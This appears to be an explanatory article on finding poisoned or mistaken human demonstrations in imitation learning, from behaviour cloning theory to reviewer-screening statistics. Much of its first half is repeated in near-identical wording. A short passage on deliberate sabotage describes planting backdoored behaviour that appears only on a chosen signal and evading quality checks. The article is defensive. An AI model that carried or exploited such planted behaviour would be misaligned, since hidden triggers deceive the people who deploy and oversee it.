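# Detecting poisoned or erroneous human demonstrations in imitation learning

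## How systems learn from demonstrations, and the ways a demonstration can be bad

Imitation learning trains a machine to do a task by having it copy recorded examples. Each example, called a demonstration, is a sequence of situations stored with the action somebody took in each one. Engineers have used imitation learning for self-driving cars, helicopters, robot arms and game-playing programs, and much the same procedure teaches a language model to answer questions. Its appeal is mostly practical, since showing a robot how to pick up a mug takes a minute, while writing a formula that rewards only picking up mugs is hard.

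A system trained on demonstrations copies mistakes along with skill, and any large collection of demonstrations contains mistakes. People slip, get bored, disagree about how to do the job, and occasionally sabotage it. Detection means finding the bad demonstrations, either before training or after the trained system has started to fail.

### Behaviour cloning and why its errors compound

The standard method, behaviour cloning, treats imitation as ordinary supervised learning. A policy is a rule that turns a situation s into an action, written π(s). Training searches for the policy whose predictions lie closest, on average, to what the demonstrators did. A robot arm's actions are lists of numbers (how far to move, how much to rotate, whether to close the gripper), so Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*,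 write the loss as a squared distance:

loss(π) = average of ‖π(s) − a‖² over all recorded pairs (s, a)

Some policies output a probability for each possible action instead of a single action. The usual loss for these policies is the average of −log π(a | s), which is small when the policy gives high probability to the recorded actions. *Data Quality in Imitation Learning*, by Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh, starts from this form. Neither formula has a term for whether an action was a good idea, so wrong actions and skilled ones have the same weight in the average.

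A second difficulty arises even when every demonstration is flawless. Training fits the policy to situations the demonstrator visited, but a running policy visits the situations its own actions produce. If a robot's hand drifts a centimetre to the left of every recorded path, no demonstration shows what to do from there, so the next prediction is likely to be worse, and the drift grows. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classic statement of this compounding error: a policy that errs with probability ε in the demonstrator's situations can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps.

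To build intuition, *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) considers a policy that errs with probability ε at each step and never recovers from its first error. The chance that the first error comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and it wastes the remaining T − t + 1 steps of a T-step task. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a task of 100 steps, the policy wastes about 4.9 steps on average, compared with 0.1 if each error wasted only the step where it occurred. Doubling the task to 200 steps raises the average to about 18.8, nearly four times as much.

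That is the worst case, since it assumes that the policy never recovers. Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, which runs the partly trained policy, asks the expert for the right action in each situation the policy reaches, and adds the answers to the training set. But experts are expensive, and most practitioners still train on a fixed set of recordings. In that setting, how fast errors grow depends on whether actions are continuous or discrete. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) constructs problems in which the errors of any smooth, deterministic policy grow exponentially with the length of the task, even though the physical system damps disturbances by itself. Predicting several actions at a time, using more complex policies, and collecting demonstrations that cover enough situations all reduce this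 growth. With discrete actions, the growth is at most polynomial. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that training with the log loss can eliminate this growth, provided that the total reward stays within a fixed range and the set of candidate policies includes the expert's own and is not too complex.

These guarantees measure the gap between the policy and its demonstrator. A policy that perfectly matches a bad demonstrator has a gap of zero.

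A low training loss is therefore weak evidence that a policy works, or that its data were clean. Mandlekar and colleagues found that choosing the version of a policy with the lowest loss on held-out demonstrations gave success rates 10% to 100% below those of the best version. This may be partly because the loss counts every moment equally. *Where Small Mistakes Matter* (Ciftci, 2026) defines the criticality of a situation as the largest drop in later success that a small, bounded change to the expert's action there can cause. A slight deviation ruins the task in a few situations but is recoverable in many others. A few wrong actions at critical moments can thus ruin the task while barely changing a loss averaged over thousands of steps.

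Language models learn from demonstrations in the same way. The situation is the prompt plus the answer so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the demonstration is an answer that a person wrote. A false claim in that answer is a wrong action. Agents that operate a computer learn from longer records. In *Qwen-CUA* (2026), each record holds the task, the screenshots, the person's keyboard and mouse actions, and the resulting states of the machine. The annotators did not explain every step, so a model was given each action and wrote the reasoning afterwards, and a filter checked that the reasoning fitted both the screen and the action. Such a filter could well pass a fluent justification for a wrong click. Training on human recordings can also make an agent worse. *ProCUA-SFT Technical Report* (Jung, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that further training of the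 agent UI-TARS 7B on AgentNet, a public set of 22,500 human recordings, cut its success on the OSWorld benchmark from 26.3% to between 8% and 10%. The drop alone does not show that the recordings contained errors, since good recordings in an unsuitable format might have the same effect.

### Errors that average out and errors that do not

Demonstrations that look equally bad on video can do very different damage. In *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*, Bedi (2026) distinguishes perturbations, which add wobble or noise to an otherwise correct demonstration, from structural errors, in which the demonstrator takes a specific wrong action at a decisive moment.

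Under squared loss, the best prediction in any situation is the mean of the demonstrated actions, so random errors tend to cancel out but consistent ones remain. If the right move is 10 mm and four shaky operators record 7, 12, 9 and 12 mm, the mean is 10 mm, and further recordings will tend to keep it near there. If the gripper should stay closed (0) but 40% of the demonstrations open it (1), the mean is 0.4, and more recordings with the same error rate won't change it. A policy that is trained on the log loss and samples its actions will open the gripper about 40% of the time. Random errors also affect it more, because it fits the whole distribution of actions and so reproduces some of the operators' shakiness.

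Bedi measured the effects of both perturbations and a structural error in a simulated task of picking up an object and carrying it to a goal. A scripted controller produced clean demonstrations, and Bedi then damaged 40% of them. The perturbations were correlated noise, tremor, cutting the episode to about half its length, and splicing in a loop. The structural error was early release, in which the gripper opened partway to the goal. Every policy trained on 150 demonstrations. Perturbations lowered the success rate from 72.0% to 55.3%, and early release lowered it from 62.7% to 36.0%.

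The result is in the direction the argument predicts, but the perturbations still lowered performance by 17 points, so they had not averaged out with 150 demonstrations. Bedi did not vary the number of demonstrations, so averaging is a plausible explanation that the experiment did not test. A recording that stops halfway also differs from the other defects in its group, because it is missing its second half and does not vary around the right action. The evidence is limited to one simple simulator, with artificial defects and three training runs per condition.

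*Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics* (2026) makes the same distinction between coherent but unwanted demonstrations and zero-mean noise, but for the purpose of removing the effect of unwanted demonstrations from a robot policy after training. In its main setting, 30 of 130 demonstrations carry the object towards a displaced release point. The motion is coherent and plausible, but on a real robot it topples the target. The study excludes zero-mean noise because ordinary fine-tuning already performs best in that case.

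### Five causes, and what the teacher knows

The form of a defect determines much of the damage. Its cause determines how hard somebody is trying to hide it.

| Cause | What the teacher knows | What the teacher controls | Usual form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips and poor skill | Notices a dropped object, seldom notices a jerky style | Effort, but not ability | Mostly perturbations; structural when the slip falls at a decisive moment |
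| Carelessness | Knows about the cut corners, may not know which recordings suffered | Pace and attention | Either: truncated or sloppy recordings, skipped steps |
| Honest disagreement about method | Believes that the demonstration is right | The choice of method | Neither, taken singly; the mixture causes the trouble |
| Deliberate degradation | Knows which recordings are bad | How many, how bad and how obvious | Either; structural errors do more harm per recording |
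| Targeted planting | Knows what behaviour should appear, and when | Actions, observations or both, in chosen recordings | Structural, confined to chosen situations |

A clumsy operator makes mistakes throughout their demonstrations and has no reason to hide them. Mandlekar and colleagues mention long recordings, noisy movement and missed grasps, and Belkhale and colleagues add pauses. A careless operator could do better but doesn't, so the quality of their demonstrations may vary from hour to hour, while a clumsy operator's is more constant.

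Operators can honestly disagree without any single demonstration being wrong. If half of them steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, a policy that outputs the mean drives into it. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, accordingly treats the averaging of distinct strategies as a separate problem from errors in fitting the recorded actions and from the drift of a running policy. Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, point out that an operator standing in the room may act on an object that the robot's cameras cannot see, so that nothing in the recording would let a policy predict the action, even though it is right. Belkhale and colleagues did find that in several human datasets, less consistent actions in the same situation often went with worse policies. But somebody who deletes the minority's recordings for that reason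 is choosing between methods rather than correcting an error, and may be discarding the better method.

The causes in the last two rows are deliberate. Someone degrading the data wants the system to perform worse in general, and can keep each recording just good enough to pass any existing checks. Someone planting a behaviour wants the system to learn that particular behaviour, and has good reason to demonstrate everything else well. A backdoor, for example, is a planted behaviour that appears only when a chosen signal is present, so the system's ordinary success rate may not change. The same five causes apply when people compare two outputs instead of demonstrating one.

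A recording of a bad demonstration does not show whether the error was deliberate. A tired operator who opens the gripper too early can produce the same file as a saboteur who does so on purpose. The two can be told apart, if at all, only by the pattern across many files, and the saboteur controls much of that pattern.

### What operators of different skill did to a policy

The best-known measurements of how ordinary demonstrators vary in quality come from the 2021 study by Mandlekar and colleagues, whose datasets and code are called robomimic. Its policies are now old, but researchers still use its data to test quality scores for demonstrations. Six people controlled simulated robot arms with their smartphones while watching a video stream in a browser. The study labels the two experienced operators "better", the two adequate ones "okay" and the two inexperienced ones "worse". On most tasks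 each person recorded 50 demonstrations, so there are 100 per label for each of those tasks. The arm moves a drink can from one bin to another in the Can task and fits a square nut onto a rod in the harder Square task. The table gives success rates for plain behaviour cloning and for a variant with a recurrent network, which retains information from earlier steps.

| Operators | Average steps per Can demonstration | Can, plain | Can, with memory | Square, plain | Square, with memory |
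|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 143 | 83.3% | 99.3% | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| Okay | 181 | 72.0% | 95.3% | 27.3% | 45.3% |
| Worse | 304 | 56.7% | 92.0% | 22.0% | 39.3% |

With the number of demonstrations fixed, the success rate of plain behaviour cloning varied by about 27 percentage points on Can and 37 on Square, depending on which operators gave the demonstrations. Adding memory to the policy closed most of the gap on Can, the easier task, but not on Square. These figures somewhat overstate every policy's performance, because the study reports the best success rate at any point in training. Each skill tier also had only two operators, so the differences may partly reflect personal style. The tiers rate operators rather than individual recordings, so a "worse" operator's best recording may well be better than a "better" operator's worst.

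What happened when the researchers pooled the tiers is more instructive, I think, than the ranking itself.

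## How systems learn from demonstrations, and the ways a demonstration can be bad

Imitation learning trains a machine to do a task by having it copy recorded examples. Each example, called a demonstration, is a sequence of situations and the action somebody took in each one. Engineers have used imitation learning for self-driving cars, helicopters, robot arms and game-playing programs, and much the same procedure teaches language models to answer questions. Its appeal is mostly practical, because showing a robot how to pick up a mug takes a minute, while writing a formula that rewards only picking up mugs is hard.

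A system trained on demonstrations copies mistakes along with skill, and large collections of demonstrations usually contain mistakes. Demonstrators slip, get bored, disagree about how to do the task, and occasionally sabotage it. Detecting bad demonstrations means finding the recordings with these problems, either before training or after the trained system starts to fail.

### Behaviour cloning and why its errors compound

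The standard method, behaviour cloning, treats imitation as ordinary supervised learning. A policy is a rule that turns a situation s into an action, in symbols π(s). Training searches for the policy whose predictions lie closest, on average, to what the demonstrators did. A robot arm's actions are lists of numbers (how far to move, how much to rotate, whether to close the gripper), so Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, write the loss as a squared distance:

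loss(π) = average of ‖π(s) − a‖² over all recorded pairs (s, a)

Some policies output a probability for each possible action instead of a single action. The usual loss for these is the average of −log π(a | s), which is small when the policy gives high probability to the recorded actions. *Data Quality in Imitation Learning* (Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh) starts from this form. Neither formula has a term for whether an action was good, so wrong actions get the same weight in the average as expert ones.

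A second difficulty arises even when every demonstration is flawless. The average covers only situations the demonstrator visited, but a running policy visits the situations its own actions produce. Suppose the robot's hand drifts a centimetre to the left of every recorded path. No demonstration shows what to do from there, so the next prediction is likely to be worse, and the drift grows. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classic statement of this compounding error. A policy that errs with probability ε in the demonstrator's situations can make as many as T²ε mistakes over a task of T steps.

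*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short intuition for how errors compound. If a policy errs with probability ε at each step, the chance that its first error comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If it never recovers, it wastes the remaining T − t + 1 steps of a T-step task. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a task of 100 steps, the expected waste is about 4.9 steps, against 0.1 if each error wasted only the step where it occurred. Doubling the task to 200 steps raises the expected waste to about 18.8 steps, nearly four times as much.

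That calculation assumes that the policy never recovers. Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, which runs the partly trained policy, asks the expert for the right action in each situation it reached, and adds the answers to the training set. But experts are expensive, and Foster, Block and Misra (2024) note in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that training on a fixed set of recordings remains the norm. They show that under the log loss the growth in error with task length can disappear, provided that the total reward stays within a fixed range and the set of candidate policies is not too complex and includes the expert's own. The results are less reassuring for robots. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) construct problems in which any smooth, deterministic policy makes errors that grow exponentially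 with task length, even though the physical system naturally damps disturbances. Predicting several actions at a time, using more complex policies, and collecting demonstrations that cover enough situations all reduce this growth.

These results measure the gap between the policy and its demonstrator. A policy that perfectly matches a bad demonstrator has a gap of zero.

A low loss is weak evidence that a policy works or that its data were clean. When Mandlekar and colleagues chose the version of a policy with the lowest loss on held-out demonstrations, its success rate fell short of the best version's by 10% to 100%. This may be partly because the loss counts every moment equally. *Where Small Mistakes Matter* (Ciftci, 2026) defines a situation's criticality as the largest drop in later success that a small, bounded change to the expert's action there can cause. A slight deviation ruins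 the task in a few situations but is recoverable in many others. A few wrong actions at critical moments barely change a loss averaged over thousands of steps.

The same ideas apply to language models. The situation is the prompt plus the answer so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the demonstration is an answer that a person wrote. A false claim in a demonstrated answer is a wrong action. Agents that operate a computer learn from longer records. In *Qwen-CUA* (2026), each record holds the task, the screenshots, the person's keyboard and mouse actions, and the resulting states of the machine. The annotators did not explain every step, so a model wrote the reasoning afterwards, based on the person's action. A filter then checked that the reasoning fitted both the screen and the action. This filter could well pass a fluent justification for a wrong click.

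Human recordings can also make such an agent worse. Jung, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *ProCUA-SFT Technical Report* that further training of the agent UI-TARS 7B on AgentNet, a public set of 22,500 human recordings, cut its success rate on the OSWorld benchmark from 26.3% to between 8% and 10%. The recordings did not necessarily contain errors, since good recordings in an unsuitable format might cause the same drop.

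### Errors that average out and errors that do not

Two demonstrations that look equally bad on video can do very different damage to what a system learns. *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (Bedi, 2026) separates perturbations, which add wobble or noise to an otherwise correct demonstration, from structural errors, in which the demonstrator takes a specific wrong action at a decisive moment.

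The distinction matters under the squared loss because the prediction with the smallest average squared error in any given situation is the mean of the demonstrated actions. If the right move is 10 mm and four shaky operators record 7, 12, 9 and 12, the mean is 10, and further recordings will tend to keep it near there. But if the gripper should stay closed (0) and 40% of the demonstrations open it (1), the mean is 0.4, and more demonstrations with the same error rate won't correct it. A policy trained on the log loss learns to open the gripper about 40% of the time. It also reproduces some of the operators' shakiness, which is part of the distribution it fits, so averaging helps less when a policy samples its actions.

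Bedi measured the effect of bad demonstrations in a simulated task of picking up an object and carrying it to a goal. A scripted controller produced clean demonstrations, and Bedi then damaged 40% of the set with either perturbations or a structural error. The perturbations were correlated noise, tremor, cutting the episode to about half its length, and splicing in a loop. The structural error was early release, in which the gripper opened partway to the goal. Every policy trained on 150 demonstrations. Perturbations lowered the success rate from 72.0% to 55.3%, and early release lowered it from 62.7% to 36.0%.

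The result is in the predicted direction, but the perturbations still lowered performance by 17 points, so they had clearly not averaged out over 150 demonstrations. Averaging remains a plausible explanation, but Bedi did not test it by varying the number of demonstrations. Recordings that stop halfway fit this explanation poorly, because they lack the second half of the demonstration rather than varying around the right action. The experiment was also limited to one simple simulator, artificial defects and three training runs per condition.

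*Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics* (2026) also separates coherent but bad demonstrations from zero-mean noise, though its purpose is to remove the effect of unwanted demonstrations from a robot policy after training. In one of its settings, 30 of 130 demonstrations carry the object towards a displaced release point. The motion is coherent and plausible, but on a real robot it topples the target. The study excludes zero-mean noise because ordinary fine-tuning already performs best in that case.

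### Five causes, and what the teacher knows

The form of a defect determines much of the damage. Its cause determines whether anybody is trying to hide it.

| Cause | What the teacher knows | What the teacher controls | Usual form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips and poor skill | Notices a dropped object, seldom notices a jerky style | Effort, but not ability | Mostly perturbations; structural when the slip falls at a decisive moment |
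| Carelessness | Knows about the cut corners, may not know which recordings suffered | Pace and attention | Either: sloppy or truncated recordings, skipped steps |
| Honest disagreement about method | Believes that the demonstration is right | The choice of method | Neither, taken singly; the mixture causes the trouble |
| Deliberate degradation | Knows which recordings are bad | How many, how bad and how obvious | Either; structural errors are likely to do more harm per recording |
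| Targeted planting | Knows what behaviour should appear, and when | Actions, observations or both, in chosen recordings | Often structural, in a few chosen situations |

A clumsy operator leaves many signs in the data and has no reason to hide them. Mandlekar and colleagues mention long recordings, noisy movement and missed grasps, and Belkhale and colleagues add pauses. A careless operator could do better but doesn't, so the quality of their work may change from one hour to the next, whereas a clumsy operator's is more constant.

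Honest disagreement between operators is hard to handle because no single demonstration is wrong. If half the operators steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, a policy that outputs the mean drives into it. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, treats this averaging of distinct strategies as a separate problem from errors in fitting the recorded actions and from the drift of a running policy. *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators* (Hejna, Mirchandani et al., 2025) describes a related problem, in which an operator with a direct line of sight sees an object that the robot's cameras cannot and responds to it. The action is right, but the recording may contain nothing that would let a policy predict it.

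Belkhale and colleagues found that, in several human datasets, policies were often worse when actions in the same situation were less consistent. But someone who deletes the minority's recordings for that reason is choosing one method of doing the task, possibly the worse one, rather than correcting an error.

Sabotage changes the problem because the teacher has something to hide. A saboteur who wants to make the system worse in general can keep each recording just good enough to pass whatever check exists, while one who wants to plant a particular behaviour has every reason to demonstrate everything else well. In a backdoor, for instance, the planted behaviour appears only when a chosen signal is present, so the system's ordinary success rate may not change. The same five causes apply when people compare two outputs instead of demonstrating one.

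A tired operator who opens the gripper too early and a saboteur who does so on purpose can produce identical recordings. Any difference between them would appear only in the pattern across many recordings, and the saboteur controls much of that pattern.

### What operators of different skill did to a policy

The 2021 study by Mandlekar and colleagues, whose datasets and code are called robomimic, provides widely used measurements of ordinary variation in how well people demonstrate tasks. Its policies are now old, but researchers have continued to test quality scores on its data. Six people controlled simulated robot arms with their smartphones while watching a video stream in a browser. Two were experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced, labelled "better", "okay" and "worse" respectively. On the Can task, in which the arm moves a drink can from one bin to another, each person recorded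 50 demonstrations, so each tier has 100. The demonstrations for the harder Square task, fitting a square nut onto a rod, are divided the same way. The table gives success rates for plain behaviour cloning and for a variant with a recurrent network, which retains information from earlier steps.

| Operators | Average steps per Can demonstration | Can, plain | Can, with memory | Square, plain | Square, with memory |
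|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 143 | 83.3% | 99.3% | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| Okay | 181 | 72.0% | 95.3% | 27.3% | 45.3% |
| Worse | 304 | 56.7% | 92.0% | 22.0% | 39.3% |

With the number of demonstrations fixed, the choice of operators changed the success rate of plain behaviour cloning by about 27 percentage points on the Can task and 37 on Square. Adding memory to the policy closed most of the gap on Can, the easier task, but not on Square. The success rates are somewhat inflated for every policy, because the study reports the best rate reached at any point in training. Each skill tier had only two operators, so the differences may also partly reflect personal style. Tiers were assigned to operators rather than to individual recordings, so a "worse" operator's best recording may well be better than a "better" operator's worst.

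Adding the 100 "worse" recordings to the 100 "better" ones lowered the success rate of plain behaviour cloning from 83.3% to 76.0% on Can and from 58.7% to 46.7% on Square. The policy with memory improved on both tasks, reaching 73.3% on Square. This difference is a good reason to define demonstration quality relative to the learning algorithm, as Belkhale and colleagues do.

Deliberate failures lowered performance more. For a diagnostic set, one experienced operator recorded two demonstrations from each of 100 starting positions, one placing the can correctly and one picking it up and tossing it out of the robot's workspace. The policy with memory succeeded 70.0% of the time when trained on all 200, compared with 92.0% when trained only on the inexperienced operators' recordings. Its results were near-perfect when trained on 100 good recordings. The comparison isn't controlled, because half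 of the paired set is deliberate failures and the operators differ, but the results are roughly what one would expect if clumsiness mostly perturbs the demonstrated actions and throwing the can is a structural error.

With larger datasets, it is hard to tell even whether the data is bad. *DROID* (2024) describes 76,000 demonstrations that 50 people collected in 564 scenes over 12 months. According to Hejna and colleagues, the developers of OpenVLA, a general-purpose robot model, gave DROID much less weight in training because it hurt performance. *OpenVLA* (2024) gives a milder account, in which the developers included DROID at a cautious 10% of the training mixture, saw that the model's accuracy in predicting its actions stayed low throughout, and dropped it for the final third of training to protect the model's quality. They suggest that fitting such varied data may take a larger share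 of the mixture or a larger model. In this account, they removed DROID as a precaution, without having measured any harm. Careless operators and legitimate variety in the demonstrations would explain the low accuracy about equally well.

### Counting what a screen catches

Any method for finding bad demonstrations needs a measure of how well it works. In a hypothetical set of ten demonstrations, three of them bad, a screen might give each a quality score and flag those below 0.60.

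| Demonstration | Quality score | True status | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | Good | No |
| B | 0.91 | Good | No |
| C | 0.88 | Bad: smooth, but releases early | No |
| D | 0.80 | Good | No |
| E | 0.74 | Good | No |
| F | 0.69 | Good | No |
| G | 0.55 | Good, though slow | Yes |
| H | 0.42 | Bad: heavy tremor | Yes |
| I | 0.37 | Good, by an unusual route | Yes |
| J | 0.20 | Bad: stops halfway | Yes |

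Precision is the share of flagged demonstrations that are bad, here two of four, or 50%. Recall is the share of bad demonstrations that the screen flags, here two of three, or 67%. Both depend on the cut-off. At 0.30 the screen flags only J, with 100% precision and 33% recall. At 0.90 it flags eight demonstrations, including all three bad ones, with 38% precision. Precision also depends on the contamination rate, the share of all demonstrations that are bad (30% here), and can fall sharply when bad ones are rare.

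AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen good demonstration scores above a randomly chosen bad one. The seven good and three bad demonstrations make 21 pairs. All seven good demonstrations outscore J, six outscore H and only two outscore C, which gives 15 of 21, or 0.71. Guessing gives 0.5, and a lower value means the score tends to rank bad demonstrations above good ones. In Bedi's test, a score that treated more varied actions as a sign of quality had an AUROC of 0.000 on perturbations because it rated the noisy demonstrations above the clean ones. Reversing the score would have made it an excellent detector, but only someone who already knew which demonstrations were bad could have known to reverse it.

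None of the three numbers measures harm. This screen misses only C, the structural error, which may do more damage than H and J together. Calculating the three numbers also requires knowing whether each demonstration is defective, which a researcher who injected the defects knows but someone screening a real dataset usually doesn't.

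## Screening the teachers while the data are collected

Finished datasets seldom come with a list of their bad demonstrations, but collectors can make a partial one. Because they choose who does the work and which tasks each person gets, they can slip in tasks whose answer they already know, give one task to several people, log how each person works, and correct people before their next recording. Most of this is no longer possible once collection ends.

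There is too much video for anyone to watch all of it. In *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future*, Yang (2026) reported for CNN that Micro1 pays about 4,000 people in 71 countries to film their housework to train robots. They send the firm more than 160,000 hours of video a month, and watching it all at normal speed would take about 1,000 full-time viewers. The founder of another supplier, Objectways, told Yang that only about half of the footage his contractors submit is usable.

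"Teachers" means both the people who record demonstrations and the people who judge them. A collector can mark a verdict such as "good" or "bad" as right or wrong, but a robot demonstration seldom has a single right answer. Collectors therefore tend to check whether the task succeeded and ask reviewers to judge the rest, which means the reviewers need checking too.

### Tests with known answers

A qualification task, given before any paid work, can show that a person understands the instructions and has the necessary skill, but it is weak evidence of how they will work three weeks later. It also fails if someone other than the person who passed does the work. *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership*, a casilli.fr commentary critical of the data supplier Scale AI, cites an investigation by Africa Uncensored into thousands of highly qualified "AI tutors" who sat idle for months while others did the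 work for minimal pay.

Data collectors sometimes rely on credentials instead of testing the teachers. Landymore, in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, summarises an Inc. magazine report on a Scale AI programme that supplied Google with supposedly expert contributors. A former manager there said that clients required certain degrees but that nobody verified them.

Hidden test items are tasks with known answers, mixed in with ordinary work so that the teacher can't tell them apart. How well they screen teachers depends heavily on how many there are. The table gives the chance of passing two such tests on good-or-bad verdicts, assuming independent answers.

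| Teacher | At least 8 right out of 10 | At least 15 right out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses every time | 5.5% | 2.1% |
| Right 65% of the time | 26% | 25% |
| Right 90% of the time | 93% | 98.9% |

In a project with 10,000 teachers, of whom 500 guess and the rest are right 90% of the time, the ten-item test would fail about 473 guessers and 667 competent people, a precision of only 41%. A collector who dismisses people after such a short test may lose more good teachers than bad ones. The twenty-item test would fail about 490 guessers and 107 competent people, for a precision of 82%. Neither test reliably screens out the mediocre teacher in the middle row, who passes about a quarter of the time.

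Collectors also have to keep the hidden test items secret. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes how Business Insider found 85 Scale AI documents, containing instructions and training data for major clients, that anyone with the link could open and, in some cases, edit. An answer key stored that way would be useless for screening. Another weakness is that collectors tend to choose test items whose answers are beyond dispute. Those are usually the easy ones, so a teacher's score on them probably overstates their accuracy on everything else.

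A collector can detect guessing without an answer key by showing a teacher the same item twice, some days apart, and counting how often the two answers match. If each item has two possible answers and the teacher is right with probability p, independently each time, the answers will match with probability p² + (1 − p)². That is 82% for someone who is right 90% of the time and 50% for someone who guesses. Repetition is poor at detecting consistent errors, however. The formula gives the same value for p and 1 − p, so the answers of someone who is wrong 90% of the time also match 82% of the time. A teacher who has misread the instructions will probably misread them the same way twice.

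### Agreement between teachers

If several people judge the same item, the collector can compare their judgments. When bad demonstrations are rare, the share of items on which two reviewers agree can greatly overstate their reliability. Suppose two reviewers each flag 10 of 100 demonstrations but have only three flags in common. They agree on those three and on the 83 that neither flagged, so their raw agreement is 86%. Two people flagging 10% at random would agree 82% of the time.

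Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa here is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The two reviewers agree only slightly more often than chance would predict. The cause might be carelessness or an ambiguous guideline. Kappa can't distinguish between these, but reading the disputed items together usually can.

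Agreement statistics describe a pair or group of reviewers, so they don't show which reviewer is better when two disagree or how to label the disputed item. A majority vote chooses a label, but it treats every reviewer as equally reliable, which the hidden items will often have shown to be false.

### The Dawid–Skene method

In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate each observer's error rates and the true answers together, without an answer key. They had medical records in mind, where clinicians may record different answers for the same patient. The method also works for reviewers who label demonstrations good or bad.

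It is easiest to see how it combines votes if the error rates are already known. One reviewer, right 95% of the time, says "bad". Two others, each right 65% of the time, say "good". Before anyone votes, good and bad are equally likely. Each vote multiplies the odds of "bad" by how much more probable that vote would be if the demonstration were bad than if it were good:

odds of "bad" = 1 × (0.95 / 0.05) × (0.35 / 0.65) × (0.35 / 0.65) ≈ 5.5

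Odds of 5.5 to 1 mean the demonstration has about an 85% probability of being bad, so the one good reviewer overrules the majority. The result also depends on the starting odds. If only 10% of demonstrations are bad, the starting odds are 1 to 9, the probability drops to about 38%, and the demonstration is labeled "good".

In practice nobody knows the error rates, so the method alternates between two estimates:

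1. Start with a rough guess at the truth for every demonstration, usually the share of reviewers who called it bad.
2. Treating that guess as correct, estimate how often each reviewer says "bad" about bad demonstrations and how often about good ones. A demonstration that is 85% likely to be bad counts as 0.85 of a bad one and 0.15 of a good one. Estimate the contamination rate in the same way.
3. Using those rates, recompute the probability that each demonstration is bad, with the multiplication above.
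4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

A small case shows the loop correcting itself. Three reviewers judge ten demonstrations and agree on three of them. Reviewer A is the lone dissenter on one, B on two and C on four. To keep the arithmetic short, give each reviewer a single accuracy and hold the starting odds at even. Measured against the majority, A is right 90% of the time, B 80% and C 60%. On the demonstration where A stands alone, the odds in A's favour are (0.9 / 0.1) × (0.2 / 0.8) × (0.4 / 0.6) = 1.5, a probability of 60%. The first pass has already overturned one majority verdict. Recounting with the new probabilities gives accuracies of 89%, 76% and 50%, and the next pass raises A's probability on the disputed demonstration to 72%. C now looks like someone tossing a coin, and C's votes count for almost nothing. (Ten demonstrations are far too few for anyone to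 act on this.)

The full method keeps two error rates per reviewer because a single accuracy figure would hide whether someone tends to miss bad demonstrations or reject good ones. A lenient reviewer, for example, might flag 40% of bad demonstrations and only 2% of good ones. A "bad" label from that reviewer raises the odds that the demonstration is bad twentyfold, while a "good" label lowers them by only about 40%.

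The method must also assume that most reviewers are right more often than wrong, because flipping every verdict and treating every good reviewer as a bad one would fit the votes equally well. Starting the calculation from the majority vote normally leads it to the sensible solution.

### How dependent errors break it

Multiplying the votes together is valid only if the reviewers' errors are independent given the true answer. If one reviewer's mistake makes another's more likely, the calculation counts the same evidence twice.

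Copying is the clearest case. Suppose the 95% reviewer says "bad" and five 65% reviewers say "good". If the five worked independently, the probability of "bad" is about 46%. If four of them copied the fifth, they supply only one independent vote between them, and the probability should be 91%. The full method makes this error worse because it estimates accuracy from agreement. It rates the five who always agree as reliable and the honest expert who keeps contradicting them as careless, so the expert's weight shrinks with each pass.

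Reviewers can make the same errors without conspiring. An ambiguous guideline can lead most of them to the same misreading, and the few who understood it will then get the highest estimated error rates. Reviewers who privately paste their items into the same chatbot will also share its mistakes. Comparing teachers with one another cannot detect errors that most of them share. Hidden test items help only if someone outside the group has established the answers.

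A third failure comes from assuming that each person's error rates stay constant. Suppose a reviewer gives 190 correct verdicts and then ten deliberately wrong ones. Their accuracy over the 200 items is 95%, the same as the expert's in the first example. If two reviewers with 65% accuracy correctly contradict one of the ten wrong verdicts, the method will still assign that wrong verdict an 85% probability of being correct.

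Comparing each person's recent work with their earlier work is the natural defence, but short bursts of bad work are hard to catch. If one item in twenty is a hidden test, a run of ten bad answers has a 60% chance of containing no test. Testing trusted people more often makes these bursts easier to catch, though most collectors would be inclined to test them less, and more of the paid work then goes to tests.

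### Who did the work, and how fast

A collector can log when a person opened and submitted each task, which account and device they used, and which version of the instructions they saw. These logs provide evidence that does not depend on the answers.

Completion time alone is an ambiguous sign of quality. Among the robomimic operators, the least skilled were the slowest. In rating work, supervisors more often worry about people working too fast, since someone who answers a long question in ten seconds probably didn't read it. But reviewers may also be fast because they are experienced, or slow because they are careful. Comparing people with their usual pace on similar items is fairer than applying one limit to everybody.

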